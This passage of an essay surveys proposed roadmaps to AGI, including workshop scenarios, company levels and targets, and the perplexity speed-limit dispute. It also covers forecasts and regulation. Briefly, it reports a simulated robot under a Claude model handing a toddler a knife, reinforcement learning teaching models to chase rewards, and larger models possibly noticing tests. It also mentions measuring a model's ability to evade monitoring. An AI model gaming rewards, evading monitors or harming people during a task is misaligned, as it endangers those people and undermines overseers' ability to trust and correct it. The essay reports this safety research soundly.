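Adams and colleagues also listed 14 areas of competence, including memory, reasoning, communication and social interaction, and deliberately left them unordered. Researchers in robotics and deep learning tended to begin with seeing and moving, while those who worked with logic began with language and inference, so any fixed order would have favoured one group. The roadmap let researchers fill in missing abilities with rough software or even a hidden human helper so that all the groups could work at once. Without an order, however, it gave researchers no guidance on what to work on next.

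They also considered the possibility that somebody would meet the list with a "big switch statement", a simple program that picks a separate narrow system for each task, which is the crudest form of the focused-first route. They did not rule this out, but they tried not to encourage it. They recommended testing a system on a few dozen related families of tasks in a setting nobody had specified in advance, such as an arbitrary preschool. Since many of the tasks involved learning, even the narrow programs behind the switch would have to learn well.

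### The seven scenarios in 2026

The milestones on the chart were scenarios, each combining a setting with tasks to perform there. The paper refers to seven scenarios but has headings for only six, though the total is seven if the virtual and robot versions of the preschool are counted separately. Developers have mostly tested their systems in other ways, so the judgements in the last column are based on the nearest available evidence.

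| Scenario | What the system has to do | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Video games | Learn many games it has never seen, using only picture, sound and controller | Close for games that wait for each move |
| Virtual preschool | Build, talk and play in a simulated classroom, with abilities like a small child's | Some single tasks |
| Robot preschool | Do the same with a physical body | Not met |
| Reading | Work through the grade-school reading curriculum and pass its tests | Passes harder tests, without the curriculum |
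| Stories and scenes | Turn a story into a film or other retelling, and describe a film in words | Largely met |
| School | Keep up with a real high-school class, academically and socially | Academic part exceeded |
| Coffee in a stranger's house | Find the kitchen, make the coffee and serve it | Parts only |

The closest existing test to the video-game scenario is ARC-AGI-3, on which the leading models now score close to 100%. But its games are grids of coloured squares that wait for the player's next move, while the workshop wanted a range that extended to fast three-dimensional games such as *Half-Life*. MuZero played 57 Atari games from the screen, but it practised each for the equivalent of years, and learning time counts in the scenario. Adams and colleagues expected systems to start with games simpler than *Pong* and move to harder ones as their senses and control improved. The models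 that do well on ARC-AGI-3 did not develop this way, but started the test with broad knowledge, most of it from text.

The change of order is clearest in reading. The scenario begins with picture books, in which the pictures tell most of the story. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 could process only text, so it could not look at the pictures, but by early 2023 it had scored 670 out of 800 on the reading and writing section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, better than 87% of test takers.

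It took two kinds of system to handle stories and scenes. In February 2024 Google showed Gemini 1.5 Pro answering detailed questions about a 44-minute silent film, and in the same month OpenAI showed Sora, which makes short videos from written descriptions. The workshop also hoped to compare AI systems with children on the same material. Current models could well retell a plot better than children but be worse at noticing small details, given how often they misread images in the science test by Han and colleagues.

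The school scenario puts the system into a real classroom as a figure on a large screen. Assessors would look at its marks, how it manages its own learning, what the other students think of it, and whether they learn more with it there. Models that earn full marks at the Mathematical Olympiad far exceed the academic requirement. However, one example task is to start with a few basic concepts and learn to solve a textbook's problems from the textbook itself, and a model already trained on thousands of textbooks cannot show that it learned from this one.

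One task in the virtual preschool is a well-known puzzle about what other people believe. Sam sees Ben put a ball in a red box and leaves the room, and then Ben moves the ball to a blue box. The system has to say where Sam thinks the ball is. Language models can answer this in words, but acting sensibly in a room is harder for them. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when they only read about the situation, but often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in it. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so the rate in ordinary use would be lower.

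Controlling a physical body adds more problems. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* reports that GPT-6 Astra, controlling two robot arms, put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but succeeded at a harder task in only 2 of 20.

The participant who wrote the Foresight Institute's account of the workshop proposed the coffee scenario, which the workshop named after Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Wozniak had doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In the test, the robot starts at the front door, explains itself, finds the kitchen and the supplies, makes the coffee to the householder's taste and serves it in another room. It may ask questions but may not receive physical help. Anyone who only wanted coffee would build a coffeemaker into the robot, so the only economical way to pass is to build a robot that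 can learn any similar chore.

Robots have now done parts of this in separate places:

- Memo, a wheeled robot from the company Sunday Robotics, made and served an espresso in a kitchen in Mountain View, as Jacobs, in *The age of household robots might finally be here*, describes. It had learned from the recorded hand movements of people wearing sensor gloves.
- A humanoid robot from the company Figure folded towels, made beds and tidied living rooms in 30 homes it had never seen, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*. In a comparison that Figure ran, a version pretrained on recordings of human behaviour completed 56% of whole tasks, while one trained from scratch completed 9%.
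- Berliner Zeitung describes a robot directed by GPT-6 Astra that explored an unfamiliar laboratory kitchen, collected bags of coffee and threw out spoiled milk. It stood still between movements while the model worked out the next step, and its finger motors overheated with long use.

None of these demonstrations covers the whole task, from entering the front door to serving the cup, and a 56% success rate is far below what a householder would accept. WFTV's *Home robots still struggle with real-world navigation and tasks* quotes a Sunday Robotics researcher who thinks the main difficulty is remembering a home while moving through it. The workshop expected general learning to be needed here, and Figure's comparison supports that.

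The workshop's axis ran from infancy to adulthood, but AI has developed in almost the reverse order, reaching research mathematics before it could make a bed. In hindsight, child development was a poor guide to where progress would come first, and Adams and colleagues were right not to put the competencies in order.

### A training plan and a map of many paths

In 2015 Tomas Mikolov, Armand Joulin and Marco Baroni, then at Facebook's AI laboratory, published *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence*. It proposed developing a machine that could communicate in ordinary language and use it to learn new skills. The machine would start in a simulated world that it experienced only as text. A scripted teacher would set tasks and give rewards, beginning with simple commands and moving on to tasks that reuse earlier skills, such as finding an object on request. People would eventually replace the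 scripted teacher.

This plan has a start, a goal and ordered steps. Gruetzemacher and Paradice call it the only description of how to train an AGI from beginning to end, but point out that it lacked concrete proposals for the harder tasks. Facebook released software for this sort of training in 2016. The three researchers had chosen a good goal, but the systems that came closest to it, beginning with GPT-3, took the steps in nearly the opposite order, learning language by predicting text and practising with rewards only later.

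Gruetzemacher and Paradice made their own proposal in 2019. They report that the organisers of the 2009 workshop had wanted a road and were disappointed to get something more like a mountain range, with many ways up and no way to tell from the bottom which was easiest. Their solution was to map many paths at once. Between 15 and 20 experts would meet for four half-day sessions:

1. They list the technologies behind current AI and vote on its most important recent milestones.
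2. One group works forward from today's technology while another works backward from different visions of AGI. For each technology, they write down what has to come before it and what it would make possible.
3. They join the results with coloured ribbon, look for gaps and split any technology that is too vague into its parts.
4. They remove what seems unimportant and add future milestones.

The result would be a network of technologies in which researchers could trace several routes to AGI and compare their costs and risks. Gruetzemacher and Paradice tried the method with a group of early-career researchers, but their paper leaves the full map to a future workshop. The process handles disagreement about routes much better than a roadmap with a single route could. Its weakness is that participants vote out ideas few of them believe in, and some of those ideas will turn out to matter.

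### LeCun's architecture

Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes a design for a machine that would learn as people and animals do, largely by watching the world. One part perceives the current situation. A world model predicts what would follow from possible actions, and a cost module scores the predicted situations, giving bad ones high scores. An actor proposes actions, a short-term memory keeps track of events, and a "configurator" adjusts the other parts to the task.

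To plan, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts the states s₁, s₂ and so on that would result. The cost of the plan is

C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T)

where C is the score from the cost module and T is the number of steps. Suppose a robot is carrying a full cup. A fast walk might have predicted costs of 1, 1 and 8, because the coffee will probably spill at the end, and a slow walk might cost 2 at each step. The totals are 10 and 6, so the robot walks slowly. It then takes the first step, looks again and makes a new plan.

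MuZero also plans with a learned model, but LeCun's model would learn mainly from unlabelled video rather than from rewards. It would also predict a summary of what happens next instead of every pixel. If a cup of coffee were falling, it would predict that the coffee will spill, but not the shape of the puddle.

Meta has built parts of this design. Its 2025 model V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan how a robot arm should pick up and place objects in laboratories it had not trained in. LeCun has since left Meta to start a company that pursues the approach. The paper leaves open how the configurator would learn to break a large task into smaller goals, which an orchestrator of focused systems also has to do. It describes a machine but sets no milestones or dates, so there are few ways to tell whether the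 work is on course.

### Scales of levels

In Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI (2023), Morris and colleagues graded AI systems separately on performance and breadth. The five grades of performance above "no AI" are emerging (equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better), competent, expert, virtuoso (at least the 99th percentile of skilled people) and superhuman (better than everyone). They graded ChatGPT at the time as an emerging general system, and AlphaFold and Stockfish as superhuman narrow systems. Like Nilsson's employment test, the scale favours neither route, because it grades only results.

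To count as competent AGI, a system must be competent at most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues left the list of tasks to later work, and a current model's grade depends heavily on that list. Claude Fable 5.2 would do very well on a list full of mathematics and programming, and worse on one full of office work, like Epoch AI's. Genewein and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, define AGI as "competent AGI". They consider current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to qualify.

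OpenAI's scale has five levels too, but they describe kinds of use. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the company had shared them with its staff. In order, the levels are chatbots, "reasoners" that solve problems as well as people do, agents that take actions, innovators that help with invention, and AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. At the time, OpenAI put itself at the first level, close to the second.

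The first three levels arrived roughly in order, but the scale doesn't define when a level has been reached, and the higher levels have begun to overlap. A system can evidently help to invent things before it can be trusted with routine office work. OpenAI's 90 solutions to open mathematical problems seem to belong to the fourth level, but the third is hardly complete, since no model in Epoch's November test met its employee standard on any task.

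### OpenAI's dated targets

OpenAI has also set targets with specific dates. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026).

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September 2026 that the company had, by its own measurements, met the first target. OpenAI defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The qualification "under human direction" is important because, in the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person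 four to eight hours.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) estimated that, between March and October, the rate at which agents succeeded on their own rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did much better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing the code that runs finished models (25%). Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over.

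OpenAI can therefore reasonably claim to have met the target as it defined it, since interns do need supervision. But OpenAI itself defined the target, took the measurements and announced the result, and the success rates it reports for shorter tasks only modestly support the claim about work that takes days. Anyone who expected an intern to finish most one-day assignments alone would say that OpenAI missed the target.

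The 2028 target is harder because the system would have to set its own research questions (Fortune, 2026). According to Infobae, the researchers who worked on pretraining GPT-6 Astra credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. Others said agents lack "research taste", although one had no confidence that people would stay ahead for long.

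OpenAI's targets are more useful than a scale of levels because they have deadlines that can be missed. But the company has published no intermediate milestones for the 18 months between the two dates. The targets are also only one company's plan, and other laboratories have no reason to organise their work around them.

### Google DeepMind's four pathways

In June 2026 Genewein and colleagues examined how AI might get from AGI to superintelligence. By their definition, a superintelligence would have to beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to work on almost any problem, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts would be limited to the technology of 2010, since otherwise they could solve any problem by first building a superintelligence. AlphaFold and AlphaGo do not count, because each is superhuman in only one domain.

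| Pathway | How it would work | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Use more computing power, larger models and more data, or run many more copies | How much ability each increase buys |
| New methods | Replace today's way of building and training models | Nobody can predict a breakthrough |
| Groups of agents | Have many AGIs work together, for example as an automated company | How abilities emerge in large groups |
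| Recursive improvement | Use AI to speed up the research that produces better AI | Whether progress would accelerate or fade |

The pathways can run in parallel and speed one another up. For example, if AI makes research faster, that could lead to better chips, which would help with scaling. Scaling is the only pathway with enough history to base a forecast on. It might be enough even if no individual system rose above human level, because millions of copies, each running much faster than a person, could together do what no human organisation can.

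All four begin at AGI. Genewein and colleagues see fairly broad agreement that current methods will not reach it without additions, and they list much longer working memory, learning that continues after release, and better decisions in changing situations. Many researchers are working on these, but the paper gives no order or dates for them. It also lists possible bottlenecks, such as a shortage of good training text later this decade, but leaves open how large each one would be.

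Its four pathways are therefore possibilities, and Genewein and colleagues present them that way, without choosing one. They recommend keeping several forecasts and revising them as evidence comes in, including figures on how much AI research is done by AI systems. OpenAI's success rates for research tasks are an early example.

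## Why no roadmap has been generally accepted

Chipmakers could agree on a roadmap partly because they all wanted smaller transistors and anyone could measure a transistor's size. Researchers working towards AGI disagree about the goal, how to measure progress and which methods will work. Companies could settle some of this by publishing their plans, but they often have good reasons not to.

### Rival definitions of AGI

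Goldfeder and colleagues, who want to replace AGI with their own goal of Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, sort definitions of AGI along two axes. One is whether the system must be able to do the tasks as soon as it is finished or only be able to learn them. The other is which tasks count: all tasks, all important tasks, all tasks humans can do, or only the important tasks humans can do. The table places the best-known definitions roughly on these axes and lists the kind of work each would reward.

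| Definition | Do or learn | Which tasks | Work it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: achieving goals in a wide range of environments | Do | Anything a computer can simulate | Learning methods that assume nothing about the domain |
| Demis Hassabis: pretty much any cognitive task humans can do | Do | Human mental tasks | One broad model, with robots left for later |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Do | Important human tasks | Automating valuable jobs, with one model or many |
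| Chollet: learning new skills efficiently | Learn | Human tasks | Ways to learn from a few examples |
| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence | Learn | Important tasks, including some humans can't do | Models that predict the world and then specialise |

The choice of definition can decide which route makes sense and which systems seem close to the goal. Suppose a company builds a thousand focused systems, puts a router in front of them and automates most paid work. Together they would meet OpenAI's definition, which refers to "systems" in the plural, but score badly by Chollet's, because their developers supplied nearly all the skills. A single model that could learn any new job in a day, but had not yet learned many, would score well by Chollet's definition and fail to meet OpenAI's.

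Small differences in wording matter too. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares the companies' definitions. Microsoft describes AGI as matching people at all tasks, Google as matching them at most cognitive tasks, and OpenAI as outperforming them at most economically valuable work. None specifies whether AI is being compared with the best person at each task, a typical one or someone picked at random. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers an "Economic Turing Test", which an AI passes if an employer hires it for a job without realising it is an AI. Mann would say that "transformative AI" had arrived once AI could pass this test for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

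Some people think AGI has already been achieved. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that it was "already here", and Elon Musk made a similar claim about GPT-4 in his lawsuit against OpenAI. In 2026, ARC Prize declined to call GPT-6 Astra AGI, although that model is far more capable than GPT-4.

Goldfeder and colleagues say a useful definition must describe something achievable, be self-consistent and allow people to measure progress. They find that every rival definition fails at least one of these tests, but some of the failures are only about words. For example, they reject Chollet's definition because he calls human intelligence general "in a limited sense", which they consider a contradiction. They also list OpenAI's definition twice in their table, once credited by mistake to Morris and colleagues, and fault it for a different reason each time.

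The objection about measurement is more serious. If AGI means being able to do most valuable work, testing a system requires a list of tasks that keeps growing. Definitions based on learning avoid the list but still need an agreed unit of learning speed.

### One scale or many

A roadmap needs a way to measure a system's progress. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that no single scale of general intelligence can provide one. Like Legg and Hutter, they understand general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, and they accept that it comes in degrees. But they see no principled way to weight the countless goals and environments.

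The ranking of two AI systems can depend on how much weight each skill gets. In an invented example, system A scores 95 at mathematics and 40 at office work, and system B scores 70 and 60. If the two skills count equally, A is ahead by 67.5 to 65. If office work counts for 60% of the total, B is ahead by 64 to 62.

People often use human ability to decide how much weight each skill should get. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that this standard keeps shifting, since people stopped treating chess as a mark of intelligence once machines mastered it. It also favours what our species is good at. IQ and similar tests do not help, because they measure puzzle solving, which may go along with wider abilities in people but need not in machines.

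They expect AI to remain "strange", superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, with surprising mistakes even in its strong areas. If so, AGI may be a poor milestone. They credit the philosopher Susan Schneider with the point that an AI could reach superintelligence by passing people in one field after another, without ever matching the human pattern of abilities. The four pathways that Genewein and colleagues describe all begin at AGI, so their starting point would be undefined.

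The argument still allows some comparisons. A system that is at least as good as another at everything ranks ahead whatever the weights, and current models nearly meet this condition when compared with GPT-3. Because today's general models differ mainly in overall ability, an average of many benchmarks is a fair summary for some purposes. It stops being one when models are close, as with Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tie on Epoch AI's index but not on its office work tasks.

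### The perplexity dispute

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* used a single number, perplexity, to report how well the company's pretrained models since GPT-3.5 had predicted text. In it, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, suggested that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay below each limit until researchers reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. This would supply part of a roadmap, because it would set agreed points and conditions for passing them, but its purpose would be to control the pace of development.

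Pachocki reports the logarithm of perplexity, or the average loss per token. OpenAI measures it on a sample of its own code held out of training. Code is more predictable than most prose, so the numbers are lower than those from the 2022 scaling law. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in steps. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Assuming natural logarithms, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 reduced uncertainty about the next token from the equivalent of 2.7 equally likely options to 2.1.

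Benchmarks wear out, because new models soon get nearly everything right. Pachocki argues that perplexity stays informative and that progress on it is the main source of surprising new abilities. The proposal admits several weaknesses:

- Companies test on different data.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score.
- Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about.
- It leaves out improvements made after pretraining.

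Two companies could get different numbers even if they used the same test data. Suppose their models predict the same program equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one company's software splits the program into 250 tokens and the other's into 200, their average losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most important is that it misses the effect of reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and the Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (IT之家) give Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models. These scores come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's benchmark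 index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on ability but not an upper one.

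The same table also gives some support to Pachocki's view. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were both released without o1's long reasoning, and the one with the lower loss scored ten points higher. Better pretraining and more reinforcement learning both raise ability, so if one reaches a limit, the other can still bring gains.

The other two drawbacks Kaplan raises concern how companies would respond to a limit. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan thinks developers could change their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, with almost no downside. They might also keep pretrained models small and rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier because flawed training tasks can teach a model to chase rewards in unintended ways. As evidence, IT之家 reports that Anthropic's automated scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for its small model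 Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2. Kaplan treats this evidence cautiously because larger models may also be better at noticing tests.

Kaplan would instead track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and would place outside auditors inside the companies. Developers would find this harder to get around than a single limit. But somebody would have to decide what happens when a model is over one limit and under another, which brings back the problem of how to weight the measures.

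Perplexity would also have been a poor guide to recent AI progress. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that OpenAI's pretraining score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Anyone who tracked only that score would have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

### The extension problem

In 2010 John Laird and Robert Wray, who study cognitive architectures (overall designs for a mind), listed a dozen requirements for a general system, including handling large amounts of varied knowledge and learning continuously while acting. A design that meets some of these requirements, even eleven of the twelve, may not extend to the rest, so a team could have to start again with a different design.

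Frontier models handle varied knowledge better than any earlier system but still do not learn continuously. Developers may be able to add continuous learning, as they added reasoning, or they may have to change how the network stores knowledge. Which of these is true determines whether current models are most of the way to AGI or follow an approach that cannot reach it, and nobody can tell from the progress so far.

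*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates the question of whether more computing power will keep producing gains from the question of whether those gains will add up to general intelligence. People often treat the two as one, but a smooth curve on a graph is evidence mainly about the first.

Even when a path can be extended, researchers cannot tell which abilities will come next. Chipmakers, by contrast, knew roughly what a 65-nanometre chip would offer years before they could make one. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear in advance which abilities would appear at which perplexity. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be and warns that developers may not be testing for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, commented that nobody on Earth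 had predicted where on OpenAI's graph each capability would appear. A roadmap for AGI could therefore schedule the next increase in computing power but not predict what the resulting model will be able to do.

### How the forecasts did

People have tried to fill this gap with forecasts. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored predictions made over the previous 18 months by superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting world events), AI researchers, company leaders and himself. Most of the figures below come from Todd (2026), *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

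| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes a person (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
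| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The last row shows the worst miss, in the order of steps as well as their timing. The researchers predicted that solving a famous open problem would take nearly thirty years. It took less than two, and robots still could not reliably load a dishwasher. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He attributes the error partly to an expected gap between solving hard problems with known answers and solving problems that need a new idea.

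Forecasts can also overestimate the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from 2025, described AI automating its own development within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who run the project behind the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, and later raised this to about 75%. Todd estimates 70% to 90%. Forecasters who expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment so far were also right. Todd's revenue forecast may turn out too high.

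In most of Todd's comparisons, people underestimated how quickly scores on existing tests would rise. But benchmark trends are not necessarily a good guide to abilities that are harder to measure, such as judgement or physical skill.

A careful model can have sound premises and still give an inaccurate date. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when AGI would arrive by comparing how much computing power it would need with how quickly developers were acquiring it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the model with predicting that growth in computing power would drive a boom in AI. But its central date, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late, so a planner who had good reason to trust the model's reasoning would still have been badly prepared.

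### Whether scaling would be enough

The most often cited survey on method comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), which published it with a report by a panel of researchers. Of those who answered, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies (*Teun van der Weij's Shortform*). Respondents chose which topics to answer, and only 36% of them, or about 170 people, answered the questions on public perceptions of AI (*AI Perception vs. Reality*), so the 76% may also be based on fewer than 475 people.

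Fortune (2025) presented the result as a sign that most academics in the field agreed with Yann LeCun that scaling up language models alone would not lead to human-level AI. That is plausible, but the respondents chose to take part, and the question covered more than language models. The question was also ambiguous, because "current approaches" might or might not have included the reinforcement learning that has since raised models' abilities so much. The respondents could have been right that scaling alone would fall short and still have greatly underestimated progress over the next two years. A majority against one method is also not agreement on another, since LeCun wants models that predict the physical world, Sutton wants agents that keep learning, and others want agents working in groups.

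The respondents did not agree that AGI should be the aim. Van der Weij reports that 77% gave higher priority to designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits than to pursuing AGI directly.

A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked a panel when they expected AGI and what would enable or block it. Asking about obstacles is more useful for a roadmap than asking about one method, because people who disagree about the date may agree on what is missing.

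More evidence may not settle the disagreement quickly. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) traces much of it to two views of what intelligence is. Realists think it is one capacity that systems have to different degrees, while pluralists think there are many separate capacities, each suited to its setting. Realists tend to see rising scores as progress towards AGI, while pluralists see them as improvement on particular tests. Realists usually treat failures as engineering problems and prefer a single general model, whereas pluralists usually treat failures as signs of a basic mismatch and prefer specialised systems.

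Oldenburg and colleagues describe a spectrum, and many researchers are somewhere in the middle. But the two views overlap heavily with the two routes, so a researcher's choice of route may depend as much on an unstated view of intelligence as on the data. Some evidence should still change researchers' minds. If general models keep overtaking specialist models in fields as different as mathematics and robotics, the pluralist position becomes harder to defend.

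### Commercial motives

Companies have strong reasons to define AGI to suit themselves. For example, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest early investor, said that Microsoft would not benefit from any AGI that OpenAI built. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to want it declared late. Fletcher and Khan discuss leaked documents that tied AGI to ChatGPT generating $100 billion in profit. By that definition, OpenAI could move closer to AGI by raising prices, or further from it by building a costly data centre, with no change in what its models could do. Fletcher and Khan also note that the partnership required independent experts to check any declaration, which reduces the problem, but the experts would still need a definition.

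Fortune points out that company leaders' forecasts of early AGI also help to justify the hundreds of billions of dollars they are spending on computing. This is a good reason to be careful with the forecasts, but not to dismiss them. In Todd's scoring, company leaders were only slightly too optimistic and did better than independent forecasters with no stake in the result. Someone who had assumed that anything the leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen months would have done well.

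Companies keep their plans private for the same competitive reasons. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes pretraining figures as closely guarded trade secrets, and Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures would give rivals a clearer view of its position. Kaplan replied within weeks, which suggests that one company's openness can encourage another's. However, each company measures loss on its own data, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights.

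Outsiders also can't check a company's schedule. In November 2026 Anthropic said it had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical opinion piece, objects that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see the new one. It accepts that something was probably delayed, because Anthropic had also disclosed a delay in a securities filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The filing is some evidence of a delay, but it gives other companies less to plan around than chipmakers had when they drew up their dates together.

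### Do the laboratories already share a plan?

One could argue that the leading laboratories have a roadmap but never jointly wrote it down. Pachocki describes a common recipe of pretraining a large model and then using methods such as reinforcement learning to bring out what it can do.

Progress at the two leading companies fits this description. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous writer, argues that this speedup came mainly from OpenAI, and that Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025. The suggested explanation is that both companies adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, one after the other. Many people have instead attributed Anthropic's jump to AI agents helping with its research. Both explanations could be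 true, and the data for individual companies are noisy, but two similar jumps are what one would expect if the companies followed the same steps at different times.

This is good evidence that the laboratories share a method. The method is not a roadmap, because it has no agreed goal and does not predict the order in which abilities will arrive. It has also changed: reinforcement learning for reasoning became a central step only after OpenAI had shown that it worked, and others then copied it. Goldfeder and colleagues warn that companies that share tools and benchmarks explore fewer alternatives and may all reach the same dead end.

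The claim that progress did not need an agreed roadmap is stronger. AI improved faster than most people expected without one. Chipmakers needed a roadmap because they had to coordinate many suppliers years ahead. A frontier laboratory does much more of the work itself, from collecting data to training and testing the model, so it can change direction within months. An agreed roadmap might even have slowed progress. If developers had followed the 2009 workshop's path through child development, they would have spent years on preschool skills before trying mathematics.

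Safety work is different because regulators, hospitals and the people who write safety tests have to prepare for new abilities before they arrive, whereas a laboratory can discover what its model does after training it. The shared recipe gives these outside groups very little warning. Pachocki thinks that AI could bring a rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring is unlikely to keep up if developers use the full speed-up.

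### The cost to planners and regulators

Regulators who want to act before a dangerous ability appears have to choose a measurable trigger, and each candidate has problems. Computing power is the easiest to write into law. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Faisal, Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer. Better algorithms had made the threshold outdated within about a year. Perplexity would account for better algorithms in pretraining but has the weaknesses Kaplan lists. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date.

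The lack of agreed milestones also affects decisions about how fast to develop AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and found that nobody had a clear answer. Qian blames anxiety about China more than a lack of data. Agreed milestones would not remove that anxiety, but they would let people say, for example, whether a six-month lead was long enough to finish a particular safety test.

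Governments also risk mistaking one group of experts for the whole field. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) cite UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who responded to a 2023 warning about human extinction as though AI experts broadly agreed. They argue that experts disagree about whether AI will transform society largely because they hold different beliefs about history and technological change, which knowing how to train a network does not settle. They recommend consulting a wider range of experts. This seems right for questions about society, though Todd's scoring is a reason not to discount people close to the technology on what models will soon be able to do.

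Without an accepted roadmap, a hospital can't plan around a date. It can't know whether a model that learns on the job will arrive next year, which would make training its own kidney model now a waste, or in ten years, which would make waiting a mistake. It can still decide what it would need to see before switching, such as a general model outperforming its own on 500 past cases, and repeat the test whenever a new model comes out. It can also avoid contracts and equipment that would take more than eighteen months to pay off, since even good forecasters have recently been wrong over that period.

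## Proposals to stop at focused systems

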